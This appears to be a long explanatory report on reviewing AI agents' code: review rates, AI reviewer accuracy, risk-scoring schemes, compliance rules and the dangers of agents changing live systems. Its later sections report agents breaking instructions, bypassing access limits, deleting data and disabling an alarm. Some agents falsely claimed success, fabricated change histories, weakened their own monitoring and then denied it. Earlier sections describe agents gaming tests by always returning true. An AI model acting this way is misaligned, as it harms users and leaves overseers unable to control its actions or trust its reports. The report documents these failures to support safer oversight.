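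Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests had no publicly recorded review of any kind. Including those that only AI tools reviewed, 84% had no recorded human review. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cited 61% as the share without human review, but that figure leaves out the pull requests reviewed only by AI tools. Some developers will have read the agent's code before opening the pull request, which leaves no record.

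In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people reviewed about 30% of the agents' and 31% of the human-written ones. This suggests that reviewers in these projects weren't neglecting AI-written code in particular, although the surveys suggest that they think it needs more review than human-written code. Their comments did differ, as about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written ones.

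### Why projects reject agents' pull requests

Rejected pull requests are a poor guide to what reviewers catch, because most rejections have little to do with anyone reading the code. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2026) sorted 600 unmerged pull requests from five agents by hand. In 38% of cases, the project closed the pull request without any meaningful human involvement. Another 23% duplicated other work, and 17% failed the automated build or tests. Wrong or incomplete code was the main reason in only 34 cases, about 6%.

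That share was higher for bug fixes. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) examined 326 unmerged fixes from the same collection of pull requests. Of these, 22% addressed a problem that another pull request had already solved, 18% failed tests, and 15% were incorrect or incomplete. Reviewers may find it easier to judge a bug fix, since the bug should be gone afterwards. The reasons for rejection varied by agent. In this sample, 55% of Codex's rejected fixes had failed tests, while 54% of Devin's were closed after a long period of inactivity.

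A team therefore can't use its rejection rate to measure how well its reviewers find faults. The rate includes changes that nobody read and leaves out every fault in the changes that reviewers approved. Before reading a change, a reviewer can quickly check whether another pull request already does the job and whether the automated checks pass. Together, these two steps would have covered about 40% of the rejections that Ehsani and colleagues examined.

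The unmerged pull requests also tended to be larger, and one maintainer complained, "This is a LOT to review." A reviewer can reasonably send back a large change and ask for several smaller ones.

### How much a team can read

If every change had the median length that Tran and colleagues found at Google, 33 lines for people and 89 for AI, a reviewer who read 300 lines an hour would need this much time:

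| Changes a day | Lines a day | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 human-written | 990 | 3.3 hours |
| 30 AI-written | 2,670 | 8.9 hours |
| 90 AI-written | 8,010 | 26.7 hours |

Reviewing thirty human-written changes a day takes each of five reviewers about 40 minutes. If the team switches to agents and releases three times as many changes, each reviewer has more than five hours of reading a day. Few would do that much, because they also have their own work.

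The true totals are probably higher, because a few very large changes add a lot of reading without affecting the median. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that the median set of edits from OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, added 52 lines, 1.9 times the median of 28 for people. The average for OpenHands was 8.1 times the average for people. One set of edits added 143,802 lines, which would take 479 hours to read at 300 lines an hour.

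Two studies provide rough evidence that 300 lines an hour is realistic. Tufano and colleagues recorded more than 50 hours of reviewing. If those hours cover the 72 reviews they analyzed and the reviewers were spread evenly over the programs, the speed was about 360 lines an hour, including time to write comments. Participants in the eye-tracking study had up to ten minutes for files of about 77 lines, or at least 460 lines an hour. Both groups read self-contained code. Reviewing a change to a live system also requires reading the surrounding code, so 300 may be optimistic for difficult changes. The developers in Tufano's study also missed half the planted issues when they worked without help.

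*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how code review changed at a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to each merge twice as many pull requests within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company had almost reached the target and labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, which had also become larger. Reviewers increasingly approved them without comment, and automated reviews soon covered more pull requests than human reviews did.

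However, the company's reverts and later fixes grew only in proportion to the number of pull requests. Automated review may have made up for the lost human attention, or the earlier human comments may have prevented few reverts. Some damage, such as code that nobody understands, would also take longer to appear. The result is evidence that reduced human review does not quickly lead to disaster, at least at a company with other checks.

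Human review also appears to decline as automation increases. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined merged pull requests in open-source projects for AI research and development. The amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when contributors were weighted equally, so a few very active contributors probably explain it. The review rate fell below 30% for contributors who ran fleets of agents, or to about 40% in projects that were active throughout the period.

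A team short of reviewing time can spend more of it on the riskiest changes. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial at Meta, described in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*. A model estimated how likely each change was to cause an incident, and the trial covered more than 15,000 changes in the riskiest 5%. For about half of them, Meta added a reviewer who knew the code and asked authors for a reason if they tried to merge without an expert's approval. These changes received more comments and revisions, and the share that had left the high-risk group by their final version rose by 9.56%. Reviewing time increased by only 0.45%. These results are encouraging, but a lower risk estimate doesn't prove that fewer incidents followed.

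### Signs that review has become a formality

A team can look for three signs, though each can have an innocent explanation. The first is a review that is too short for the size of the change. At 300 lines an hour, an 89-line change takes about 18 minutes to review, so someone who approves it two minutes after opening it either read nearly 2,700 lines an hour or didn't read it all. A long review time doesn't show that the reviewer read carefully, because they may have left the page open during lunch. A team could list every approval faster than 1,000 lines an hour and look at a few each month. Some will be harmless, such as a renamed function that appears in 200 places.

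Approvals without comment are harder to interpret. Farrag cites a study of open-source projects in which the median pull request had no comments on specific lines, whether an agent or a person wrote it. A small, clean change may need none. A rise in the share of changes over 100 lines approved without comment, from 20% to 70% within a year, would be more worrying. The team should not set a target for comments, because reviewers can easily meet it with useless ones. Duma and colleagues counted even "lgtm", short for "looks good to me", as human review.

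The number of reviews is no better as a measure. Kraishan found that Copilot pull requests with review records averaged 3.6 human reviews, while pull requests from Devin and Codex typically got one or two quick ones. Yet Devin had the highest revert rate of the five agents and Codex the lowest.

Planting faults is a more direct test. Someone adds a known fault to a copy of a real change and sends it for review in the usual way. The faults should resemble those that have harmed the system before, including missing lines, and the tests should not catch them. The payment function without its key would be a good example. Reviewers should know that the team does this from time to time, and the person who planted the fault must make sure the copy can't be merged.

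A team whose reviewers find nine of 20 faults has no reason for alarm, since unaided developers in the 2024 experiment missed half the planted issues. With so few faults, the true rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 68%, so small differences between quarters mean nothing. If reviewers find only one or two of the 20, they are probably approving changes without reading them. The team should then reduce the number or size of the changes before blaming the reviewers, who may have more to read than they can manage.

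### Understanding the code

Review also means that at least one more person understands the change, which is useful even if the change has no faults. Farrag's summary of a 2013 study at Microsoft lists shared knowledge, awareness of colleagues' work and alternative solutions among the benefits of review. When an agent writes the code, the reviewer may be the only person who knows how it works, because there is no human author.

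If the payment service fails a month after the shop released its repaired retry code, an engineer who knows about the key can safely let the program try again. One who doesn't may turn off the retries and lose sales, or repeat the payments by hand and charge people twice. Kalache warned that developers are becoming less familiar with their own code, and that the small teams who look after live systems have to deal with the results.

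Unclear ownership seems to concern reviewers more when AI wrote the change. In the survey by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 29% named it as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written pull request, compared with 15% for a human-written one. People also use review to share knowledge, which AI tools mostly don't do. Zhong, Noei and colleagues found in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) that more than 95% of AI reviewers' comments suggested improvements or reported defects, while people also commented on understanding, testing and knowledge that others should have.

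A clear explanation can give someone a false sense of understanding. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office work in which fluent AI help made people feel they understood a great deal but taught them the least. It's therefore better to ask reviewers to predict what the code will do than to ask whether they understand it. Before approving the payment change, the reviewer could write down what the customer and the bank would each see if the first answer got lost, then run that case. If the prediction is wrong, the reviewer isn't ready to approve the change, even if the code is right.

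## Which changes need a human reader, and what can replace one

At 90 changes a day, reviewers can't predict what each change will do and then run it to check. Some teams still have a person read every change, while others have a person read only the changes above a set level of risk. A few teams have stopped reading code and put the effort into specifications and automated checks instead.

### A person reads every change

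The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, accept AI-written code only if a person takes responsibility for it. *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the kernel's documentation, makes the human submitter responsible for reviewing all of the code, and the maintainers also hold the submitter responsible for any bugs or security flaws. AI agents may not add the "Signed-off-by" line, in which contributors certify that they have the right to submit the code. A separate "Assisted-by" line discloses the use of AI. The maintainers agreed on these rules after months of fierce debate, according to Tom's Hardware.

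The best argument for this policy is that people who have to answer for a fault have a reason to read the code, and a colleague can ask them a year later why it works as it does. The policy also doesn't require anyone to predict which changes are dangerous. Such predictions are hard, as the one-line edit that would have broken authentication at Anthropic shows. But a signature doesn't prove that the signer read the code carefully, and if agents produce more code than the reviewers can read, reviewers may sign changes they haven't read.

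### A person reads the risky changes

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer rose by 51% in a year and the amount of code in each roughly doubled. That is about three times as much code per developer, and the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Meta argues that human review should depend on risk, so that harmless changes don't compete with dangerous ones for reviewers' limited time.

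Meta's RADAR system decides which changes can skip human review. An AI-generated change usually has to pass three checks. First, fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as code that affects financial reporting. A statistical model then estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident, and normally only the safest 20% of changes qualify, or the safest 50% for types of task with a good record. Finally, an AI reviewer reads the code and must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that every edit is of a safe kind, such as removing unused code. Approved changes wait for a set time before they merge, so a person can still reject them.

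RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR is designed to select the changes that look safest, which would have failed less often even without review. The figures are good evidence that Meta can identify safe changes. To learn what human reviewers would have added, Meta would have to send them a random sample of the eligible changes and compare the results.

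Anthropic has moved more gradually toward using risk to decide which changes people read. The AI reviewer it launched in March 2026 comments on pull requests but leaves approval to people. By July, the team behind its coding agent, Claude Code, was increasingly letting the AI reviewer handle the "outer layers" alone, while code owners still reviewed the most critical changes by hand, according to two team members quoted in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026).

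The team took more than six months to reach this point. It began with human review of everything and dropped it for particular files once the AI reviewer was catching 100% of the issues in them. After an incident, the team adds the responsible change to a set of test cases so that later versions of the reviewer don't miss the same fault. This is a sensible way to build trust, but the 100% can cover only issues that somebody noticed, so a fault that both the people and the AI reviewer missed would not have lowered it.

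### Nobody reads the code

StrongDM, a security software company, set up an AI team whose rules barred people from writing or reviewing code. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that tests alone were not enough, because the agents soon took shortcuts, such as writing code that always returns "true" to pass a narrow test.

So the team wrote *scenarios*, each describing something a user wants to do from start to finish. It often keeps them outside the codebase so that an agent can't fit its code to them. An AI model judges what share of the attempts would satisfy the user. The team also built working copies of outside services, including Slack and Google Docs, and can run thousands of scenarios an hour against them. It can use the copies to test failures that would be too dangerous to try on the real services. Testing against these copies is far more demanding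 than testing against a mock that always accepts a refund, but a copy can still differ from the real service in ways its builder didn't notice.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that makes human review optional. The company's agent, Codex, writes every line of the team's product, and other agents do almost all the reviewing. The team merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce changes much faster than people can read them, a team loses more by waiting than by correcting mistakes later. He adds that merging with so few checks would be irresponsible for a team that produces changes more slowly.

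That argument works best where faults do little harm. The product was an internal beta with hundreds of users at OpenAI and some outside testers. A shop that has charged a customer three times can't easily undo the harm. The OpenAI team also spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code until it automated much of the work. It doesn't yet know how well the design will stay coherent over several years.

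There is a broader case for giving up line-by-line reading. Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, suggests in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (2026) that teams may have been using code review to solve the wrong problems. Most issues reviewers find concern how easily people can understand the code, which matters less if only agents will edit it. Reading may also not give anyone a full understanding of a large system. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, nobody keeps a complete picture of Claude Code's codebase in their head.

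The main objection again concerns responsibility. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach inverts how people assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation isn't ready for it. If an intruder gets into a customer's servers through code that nobody read, the company can't point to anyone who should have noticed the fault. It can still accept responsibility as a company, but it then has to show that its automated checks were good enough.

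### How many faults AI reviewers find

Measurements published in 2026 of how often AI reviewers find faults vary widely. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects, each containing a fault that people had found and fixed. The best model, Claude Opus 5, included the fault among its five most serious comments 71.9% of the time. A review cost $2.97 on average and took just under ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, included the fault 47.7% of the time, so the newest models probably do better than Opus 5.

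The leading models did up to 25.5% worse on code from a large company. Only 23% of the faults there were visible in the edited lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Finding the others required knowledge of the rest of the project or evidence from running it. The six large models whose failures the researchers examined more closely opened the faulty file in 96% of open-source reviews but identified the fault in only 56%. They seldom ran the code. A confident description can also mislead an AI reviewer, as it can a human one. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment and the pull request's description both stated what the code was supposed to do.

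Other studies found much lower rates. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the best systems found about a third of the known faults in 174 changes. The models were older, and the simplest setup made a single pass over the edited lines, while the agents in the study with higher rates could search the whole project and run code. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), existing tools, including Claude Code and Codex, found about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised.

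In the study by Pereira and colleagues, AI judges rated 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known faults. A team that chooses an AI reviewer by the quality of its comments could easily end up with one that misses almost every serious problem.

Few researchers measure false alarms. Yang and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, but Claude Opus 5 made about six comments on each change, and only one had to match the known fault for the review to count as a success. Some of the others were probably right too. At six comments per change, 90 changes a day would produce about 540 comments, and somebody would have to decide which ones matter. Anthropic reported that its engineers disagreed with fewer than 1% of its AI reviewer's findings. That is encouraging, but engineers who ignore a comment may not record a disagreement.

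False alarms do more harm when the reviewer can edit the code. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) asked agents to review and fix five correct pull requests, with 25 runs for each model. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary edits in 64% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Claude Fable 5.1 made unnecessary edits in 80% and deleted the new feature in the other 20%. When an automatic rule checker first reported nothing to fix, the agents left the code alone in all 75 runs. Five pull requests is a very small sample, and the agents may have taken the instruction to "fix" as a sign that something was wrong, though teams do give agents instructions like this.

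Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, measured what such edits do to correctness. One model solved 116 programming problems, and a second read each solution and returned a final version without running it:

| Writer | Solved without review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

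When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it repaired three wrong ones but broke 13 correct ones. Review helped when there were many mistakes to find and did harm when a weaker reviewer rewrote good code. An AI reviewer should therefore report faults without changing the code. For a serious fault, it can also supply a failing test, which is quicker to check than an argument. Asking for a longer explanation may not help. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate prompts can make models criticize correct code more.

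### Faults that every check misses

Two checks used together can let through many more faults than their separate results suggest. Suppose tests miss 20 of every 100 faults and an AI reviewer, used alone, misses 30. If their errors are independent, the reviewer misses 30% of the 20 faults that the tests missed, so 6 get through. But if the reviewer tends to miss the same faults as the tests, it might miss 80% of those 20, and 16 would get through.

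| Out of 100 faults | Independent errors | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and reviewer both miss | 6 | 16 |
| Only the reviewer misses | 24 | 14 |
| Reviewer misses in total | 30 | 30 |

A team that tests the reviewer on a general collection of faults will measure a miss rate of 30% in both cases. To measure how much protection the reviewer adds, the team has to test it on faults that the other checks missed.

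The open-source projects give some evidence of how large the overlap is. Claude Opus 5 missed about 20% of the faults that human reviewers had caught before merging, and about 36% of those they had missed. The sample was split evenly between the two kinds, so people and the model together would have missed about 18% of all the faults. If the model had had the same overall miss rate but been equally good at both kinds, they would have missed about 14%. The overlap between AI reviewers and tests may be larger or smaller than this overlap between AI and people.

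Anthropic's review of past claude.ai incidents is a harder test, because those bugs had passed every check in use at the time. The company's AI reviewer would have caught about a third of them. If it caught the same share of the 20 faults that the tests missed, about 13 would get through, which is closer to 16 than to 6.

Using the same model to write and review code probably makes the overlap worse. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. Of the respondents, 47% said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote, and only 14% had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

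Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Opus together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from combining two different models. The study is small, and some of its records are incomplete.

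A second model can misread an ambiguous request in the same way as the first. Giving the reviewing model different information, such as the managers' table of expected refunds and the limits of the live database, and having it run the code is probably more useful than relying on a second model alone. The team can then check how many of the last 20 faults that passed its tests and reached users the reviewing model finds in the original changes.

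### What a formal proof can show

A *formal proof* is a mathematical argument, checked step by step by a computer, that a program meets its specification for every permitted input. It is much stronger than testing, because a proof is impossible if the program violates its specification for even one account number in a billion. Proofs used to take experts far longer to write than the code, but AI is reducing the work required.

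But a proof shows only that the code agrees with the specification. If the refund specification counts 30 days from the order, code proved to match it will give the customer with the coat store credit. A specification can also leave out a requirement that seemed too obvious to write down. For example, a program that never issues refunds satisfies the rule "refunds never exceed what the customer paid."

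Proofs also depend on assumptions about everything outside the program. The shop could prove that its payment code sends the same idempotency key with every attempt, but a customer could still be charged twice if the payment service doesn't recognize the key. Similarly, a correct proof that each server opens at most 20 database connections would not stop the shop from running out of connections with 20 servers.

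With formal proof, a person therefore reads the specification instead of the code. This can save a lot of time, because a page of rules may cover thousands of lines of code, and the managers may be able to check the rules themselves if someone translates them into plain language. Formal proof works best for small, stable parts with exact rules, such as calculating refunds or deciding who may see an order. It is much less useful for a new checkout page, where the main question is whether customers understand it.

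### Sorting changes by risk

Most teams will probably choose which changes to read based on risk, because they can't read everything and their software is too important to leave entirely unread. Yang and colleagues conclude that current evidence supports dropping human review only for narrow changes with minor consequences. The software engineer Addy Osmani says that, at minimum, a person should assess the security of any code that touches logins, payments, secrets or untrusted input.

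A more complete scheme gives each change 0, 1 or 2 points on five questions:

| Question | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the team undo the harm? | Yes, a rollback is enough | Yes, with hours of repair work | No, for example if money or data is gone |
| How large is the blast radius? | One minor page or internal tool | One feature | Checkout, login or a resource that many parts share |
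| How sensitive is the data? | Public | Internal | Personal, payment or secret |
| How new is this kind of change? | The team has made many like it | A familiar method in a new place | A new method, library or service |
| How strong are the tests? | They detect planted faults | They pass, but nobody has checked them | No test covers the likely failure |

A person who knows that part of the system reads a change before release if it gets 2 points on any of the first three questions or a total of 5 or more. The first condition prevents good tests from canceling out the danger of an irreversible mistake. Otherwise, a change with 3 or 4 points can go live after automated checks, and a person reads it within a day. With 2 or fewer, automated checks are enough. These thresholds are a starting point, and a team should adjust them when it sees which changes fail.

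The shop might sort five changes like this, in the order of the questions:

| Change | Points | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake on a help page | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 | 2 | Automated checks only |
| Let customers sort products by price | 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 | 3 | A person reads it within a day |
| Try a payment again after a timeout | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 8 | A person reads it before release |
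| Delete accounts that nobody has used for five years | 2, 1, 2, 1, 1 | 7 | A person reads it before release |
| Raise each server's database connections from 10 to 20 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2 | Automated checks only |

A short edit can be very dangerous, so the size of a change isn't one of the questions that decide whether a person must read it. But long changes take more effort to check, and AI reviewers find fewer faults in them, so before sorting changes, a team can send back any that are too long to read properly.

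### When a dangerous change looks safe

The last decision in the table is wrong, because the database edit can stop the shop for many customers at once. All 20 servers share the database, which allows only 250 connections. The edit should get 2 points for blast radius and 2 for tests, since no test covers the combined load, and with that score a person should read it before release. Someone who sees only the changed line could reasonably give it 2 points overall, because it is a single number in a settings file, the team has changed such numbers before, and restoring the old value takes a minute.

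Sending the change to any available reviewer may not help, because someone who doesn't know the database limit will see the same harmless-looking number. The person who runs each part of the system should therefore set minimum scores for its files in advance. Any edit to the connection settings would then automatically get 2 points for blast radius and go to the database administrator. Meta's system similarly doesn't let human-written changes skip review if they touch certain files or contain certain phrases.

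Statistical risk scores have the same weakness. Adams and colleagues give the example of a score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 10 of 10,000 changes would cause an incident, people would read 1,000 changes, including 6 of the dangerous ones. The other 4 would be among the 9,000 that the score rated safer. Reading only the flagged changes uses reviewers' time efficiently, but a change that skips review still needs a canary release and a working rollback.

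A risky change can also be split across pull requests that each look harmless. One pull request adds a function that deletes old accounts but doesn't use it yet. A week later, another turns the function on by changing a setting from "off" to "on". Both get low scores, so the code starts deleting accounts without anyone having read it. To prevent this, the team should score code by what it could do once it is in use, and score a setting by what it switches on. An agent can suggest the score, but it shouldn't be able to lower the minimum score for a file.

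A good record can also give false confidence. Meta requires some types of automated task to go 60 days without an incident before their changes can skip human review. If a type of task has produced 300 changes and no incidents, its true incident rate could still be as high as 1%. At 50 changes a day, that would mean an incident every two days on average.

Regularly sampling the changes that skip human review can reveal mistakes in the sorting. If 54 of 90 daily changes skip review and a person reads one in 20 of those, they read about three a day. This takes about 50 minutes at 300 lines an hour, assuming each change is as long as Google's median AI-written change. The reader should check the points each change received as well as its code, because one wrong score may have let many similar changes through.

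### Where the rules require a person

Companies that handle card payments must follow the card industry's security standard, PCI DSS. Version 4 requires them to review their own software for security weaknesses before release. The review can be manual, automated or both. In a manual review, the reviewer can't be the author, and management must approve the result. Every change to a live system also needs documented approval from an authorized party.

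An AI reviewer can therefore do the security review if it looks for the right weaknesses and the team fixes what it finds before release, but it probably can't approve the change. A company would have to convince its assessor that a model counts as an authorized party, and having a person approve the change is much easier.

For financial reporting, the main concern is *separation of duties*, which means that nobody can both write a change and release it without someone else's approval. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires companies listed in the United States to assess their controls over financial reporting. Auditors examine how companies control changes to the programs behind their accounts, although the Act doesn't mention code review. The shop's refund code would be one of these programs if the shop were listed.

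An AI reviewer is a poor substitute for the second person. An engineer who can edit its instructions could get it to approve their own change, and would then control the whole process alone. Meta excludes code covered by the act from RADAR's automatic approval. Anthropic advises that separation of duties holds only if branch protection requires a person's approval. Requiring a set number of approvals isn't enough, because GitHub can count a bot's approval. Anthropic also recommends canceling approvals when someone adds edits, and keeping code owners' credentials away from agents, which could otherwise approve changes in the owners' names.

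## What changes when the tool acts on live systems itself

Required approvals work because a change has to wait for them. An agent that can run commands on the live system doesn't have to wait, and its commands can change the database or the servers within a second. Even if it is no worse than an agent that opens pull requests, more of its mistakes take effect, and they can be harder to undo.

### One error rate, two results

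The expected loss from an action is the chance that it is wrong, times the chance that nothing stops it, times the damage it would do. Suppose an agent working for the online shop gets 1% of its actions wrong, and each wrong action that takes effect costs $10,000.

If the agent only suggests changes, perhaps 20% of the wrong ones reach production. This assumes that tests and staging miss 40% of them and that reviewers then miss half of those, the share that unaided developers missed in the 2024 experiment with planted faults. If the agent applies changes directly and nobody has to approve its commands, all the wrong ones take effect.

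| Out of 1,000 actions | Suggested | Applied directly |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong actions that take effect | 2 | 10 |
| Total loss | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected loss per action | $20 | $100 |

A better model would reduce both losses, but applying changes directly would still cost five times as much as suggesting them. At an error rate of 0.2%, direct application would cost $20 per action, while suggestions would cost $4.

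The gap shrinks if the checks are poor. If reviewers approve everything unread, 40% of the wrong suggestions get through, and direct application costs only two and a half times as much. Approval prompts, which make an agent ask before it runs a command, also narrow the gap, but only if people read the command before they agree, and they may not. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool. In it, 96% didn't trust AI code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before saving it to the project's history.

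The table also assumes that a wrong action does the same damage in both modes, but a wrong action can do much more damage when the tool applies it directly.

### How a small mistake grows

Suppose the shop's live database is running out of space, and an engineer asks an agent to free some. The accounts department's old export program reads a table of old refunds in that database every midnight, but the program isn't in the repository. The agent finds no code there that uses the table, and concludes that the table is no longer needed.

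An agent that can only suggest changes would submit the command to delete a database table in a pull request, where the database administrator would probably recognize the table's name and refuse. With direct access, the agent deletes the table before anyone knows about the command. A staging environment doesn't catch the mistake either, because the agent never runs the command there.

The deletion is also harder to undo than a faulty edit to the code, because rolling back the code doesn't restore deleted refund records. The team has to restore them from a backup, which won't include anything recorded after it was made. If an agent deleted the shop's orders at 3 p.m. and the last backup was from midnight, about 31,000 orders would be missing, assuming the shop takes 50,000 a day at a steady rate. Restoring a backup also can't undo an email to 10,000 customers or a payment that has already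 gone out.

The agent could delete the table because it was using the engineer's permissions. An engineer might need the right to delete tables twice a year and will normally use it carefully. An agent that inherits the engineer's access has that right during every task, even when asked only to tidy up log files. The worst damage it can do therefore depends on the engineer's permissions, however small the task.

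One wrong assumption can also lead to many wrong commands. After deleting old refunds that it wrongly considers useless, the agent may delete their backups to free more space, then turn off an alarm that reports a missing table. In a pull request, a reviewer could see all three steps before any took effect. If an agent runs 30 commands and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 26%. In practice, errors tend to share a cause, so fewer tasks contain an error than this calculation suggests, but a task with one error is more likely to contain others.

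Finally, the agent writes a report such as "Freed 40 GB, no alarms." Both statements are true, but the only reason there were no alarms is that the agent turned one off. A pull request reviewer can compare the summary with the edits, but when an agent changes a live system directly, many people will read only the summary, which was written by the same agent that made the mistake. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and that one had then falsely denied it.

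### What 547 incident reports have in common

The 547 safety failures that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed among 16,586 public reports include real examples of each of these problems. Of the 326 that they rated as high or critical in severity, 150 were critical, the worst grade. These were the five most common types of failure:

| Type of failure | Incidents | Share of the 547 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
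| Breaking an explicit instruction | 221 | 40.4% | In the Cloudflare Workers case, the agent edited existing files after the developer had forbidden it. |
| Destroying data, code or system files | 134 | 24.5% | An agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code in an eight-hour session and added 555 lines that didn't work. |
| Bypassing access limits | 100 | 18.3% | An agent left the folder it was allowed to use and edited another project's source code. |
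| Losing track of earlier instructions or the state of the work | 89 | 16.3% | An agent relied on an outdated file and proposed replacing a login system that worked. |
| Claiming to have done something without evidence | 86 | 15.7% | An agent repeatedly claimed to have undone an edit that was still there. |

The researchers could assign several types to one incident, so the shares can't be added together. They call the last type "deception", but say they use the word to describe what the agents wrote, without implying intent. In another 53 incidents, agents went further and produced false evidence. One caused a crash and then invented a history of code changes that put the blame elsewhere.

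Most of these failures concern what the agent did while working, which ordinary tests of the finished code don't check. Only ten incidents involved calls to nonexistent functions in real libraries, a well-known AI error that tests usually catch.

About 75% of the incidents disrupted a system's operation, 31% caused data loss and 18% involved a security breach. Many of the paper's examples happened in a developer's own project, so we can't use the study to estimate how often agents damage production systems.

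More than 65% of the incidents happened while agents were fixing bugs or setting up and configuring systems. Both jobs require permission to change things. The researchers rated about two-thirds of the failures in these jobs as high or critical in severity, but fewer than half of those in documentation and optimization. This supports giving agents narrower access when a task doesn't require changes.

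The $2,400 cloud bill also received the worst grade, although the developer lost no data and nothing crashed. Anyone who had read the agent's plan first could have questioned the oversized database. Only two of the 547 incidents were of this type. Such waste may be rare, or people may not notice it.

### Why the reports can't give a failure rate

Nobody knows how many sessions produced the 547 confirmed failures, because people seldom report jobs that went well. The rate would be about one confirmed failure in 1,800 sessions if there were a million sessions, or one in 1.8 million if there were a billion. The reports are consistent with either rate, and many failures are never reported.

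For the same reason, the figures can't show which jobs or products are the most dangerous. Bug fixing may top the list because people ask agents to fix bugs more often than anything else. Many of the incidents involved a few tools, such as Claude Code, and Al Hasan and Biswas attribute this to the tools' popularity and busy issue pages. Companies that lose data on internal systems rarely report it publicly, so their incidents are probably underrepresented.

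The study also concludes that agents seldom stop safely when they can't complete a task, and instead make unauthorized edits or claim success. The researchers counted 155 unauthorized modifications in the bug-fixing incidents. But a developer has no failure to report when an agent stops and asks for help, so the incidents show that agents sometimes carry on when they should stop, but not that they usually do.

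Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. The researchers recorded roughly twice as many failures in July 2025 as in June, which could mean that agents became more reckless or that more people began to use them. Failures in which an agent lost track of its instructions or its work fell from 22 in September 2025 to five in January 2026. The researchers think newer models that can handle longer sessions may explain the fall, but they can't confirm it because most reports omit the model version.

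The reports are still useful because they describe what can go wrong. A team can check whether its own setup would allow each of the five common types of failure. To learn how often these failures happen, the team would have to log every command its agents run on live systems, including the successful ones, and count how many needed repair.

### The Cost Explorer outage

The dispute over Amazon's coding agent Kiro is about a December 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud division. The outage affected Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China.

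Four people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that the outage lasted 13 hours, that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. An environment is the set of servers and settings that a service runs on. Rebuilding one is often a sensible way to repair a test system because nobody depends on it, but in production, customers lose the service until the new environment works.

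The newspaper also reported that Amazon's cloud division treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineers who ran them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which changes like these would normally require.

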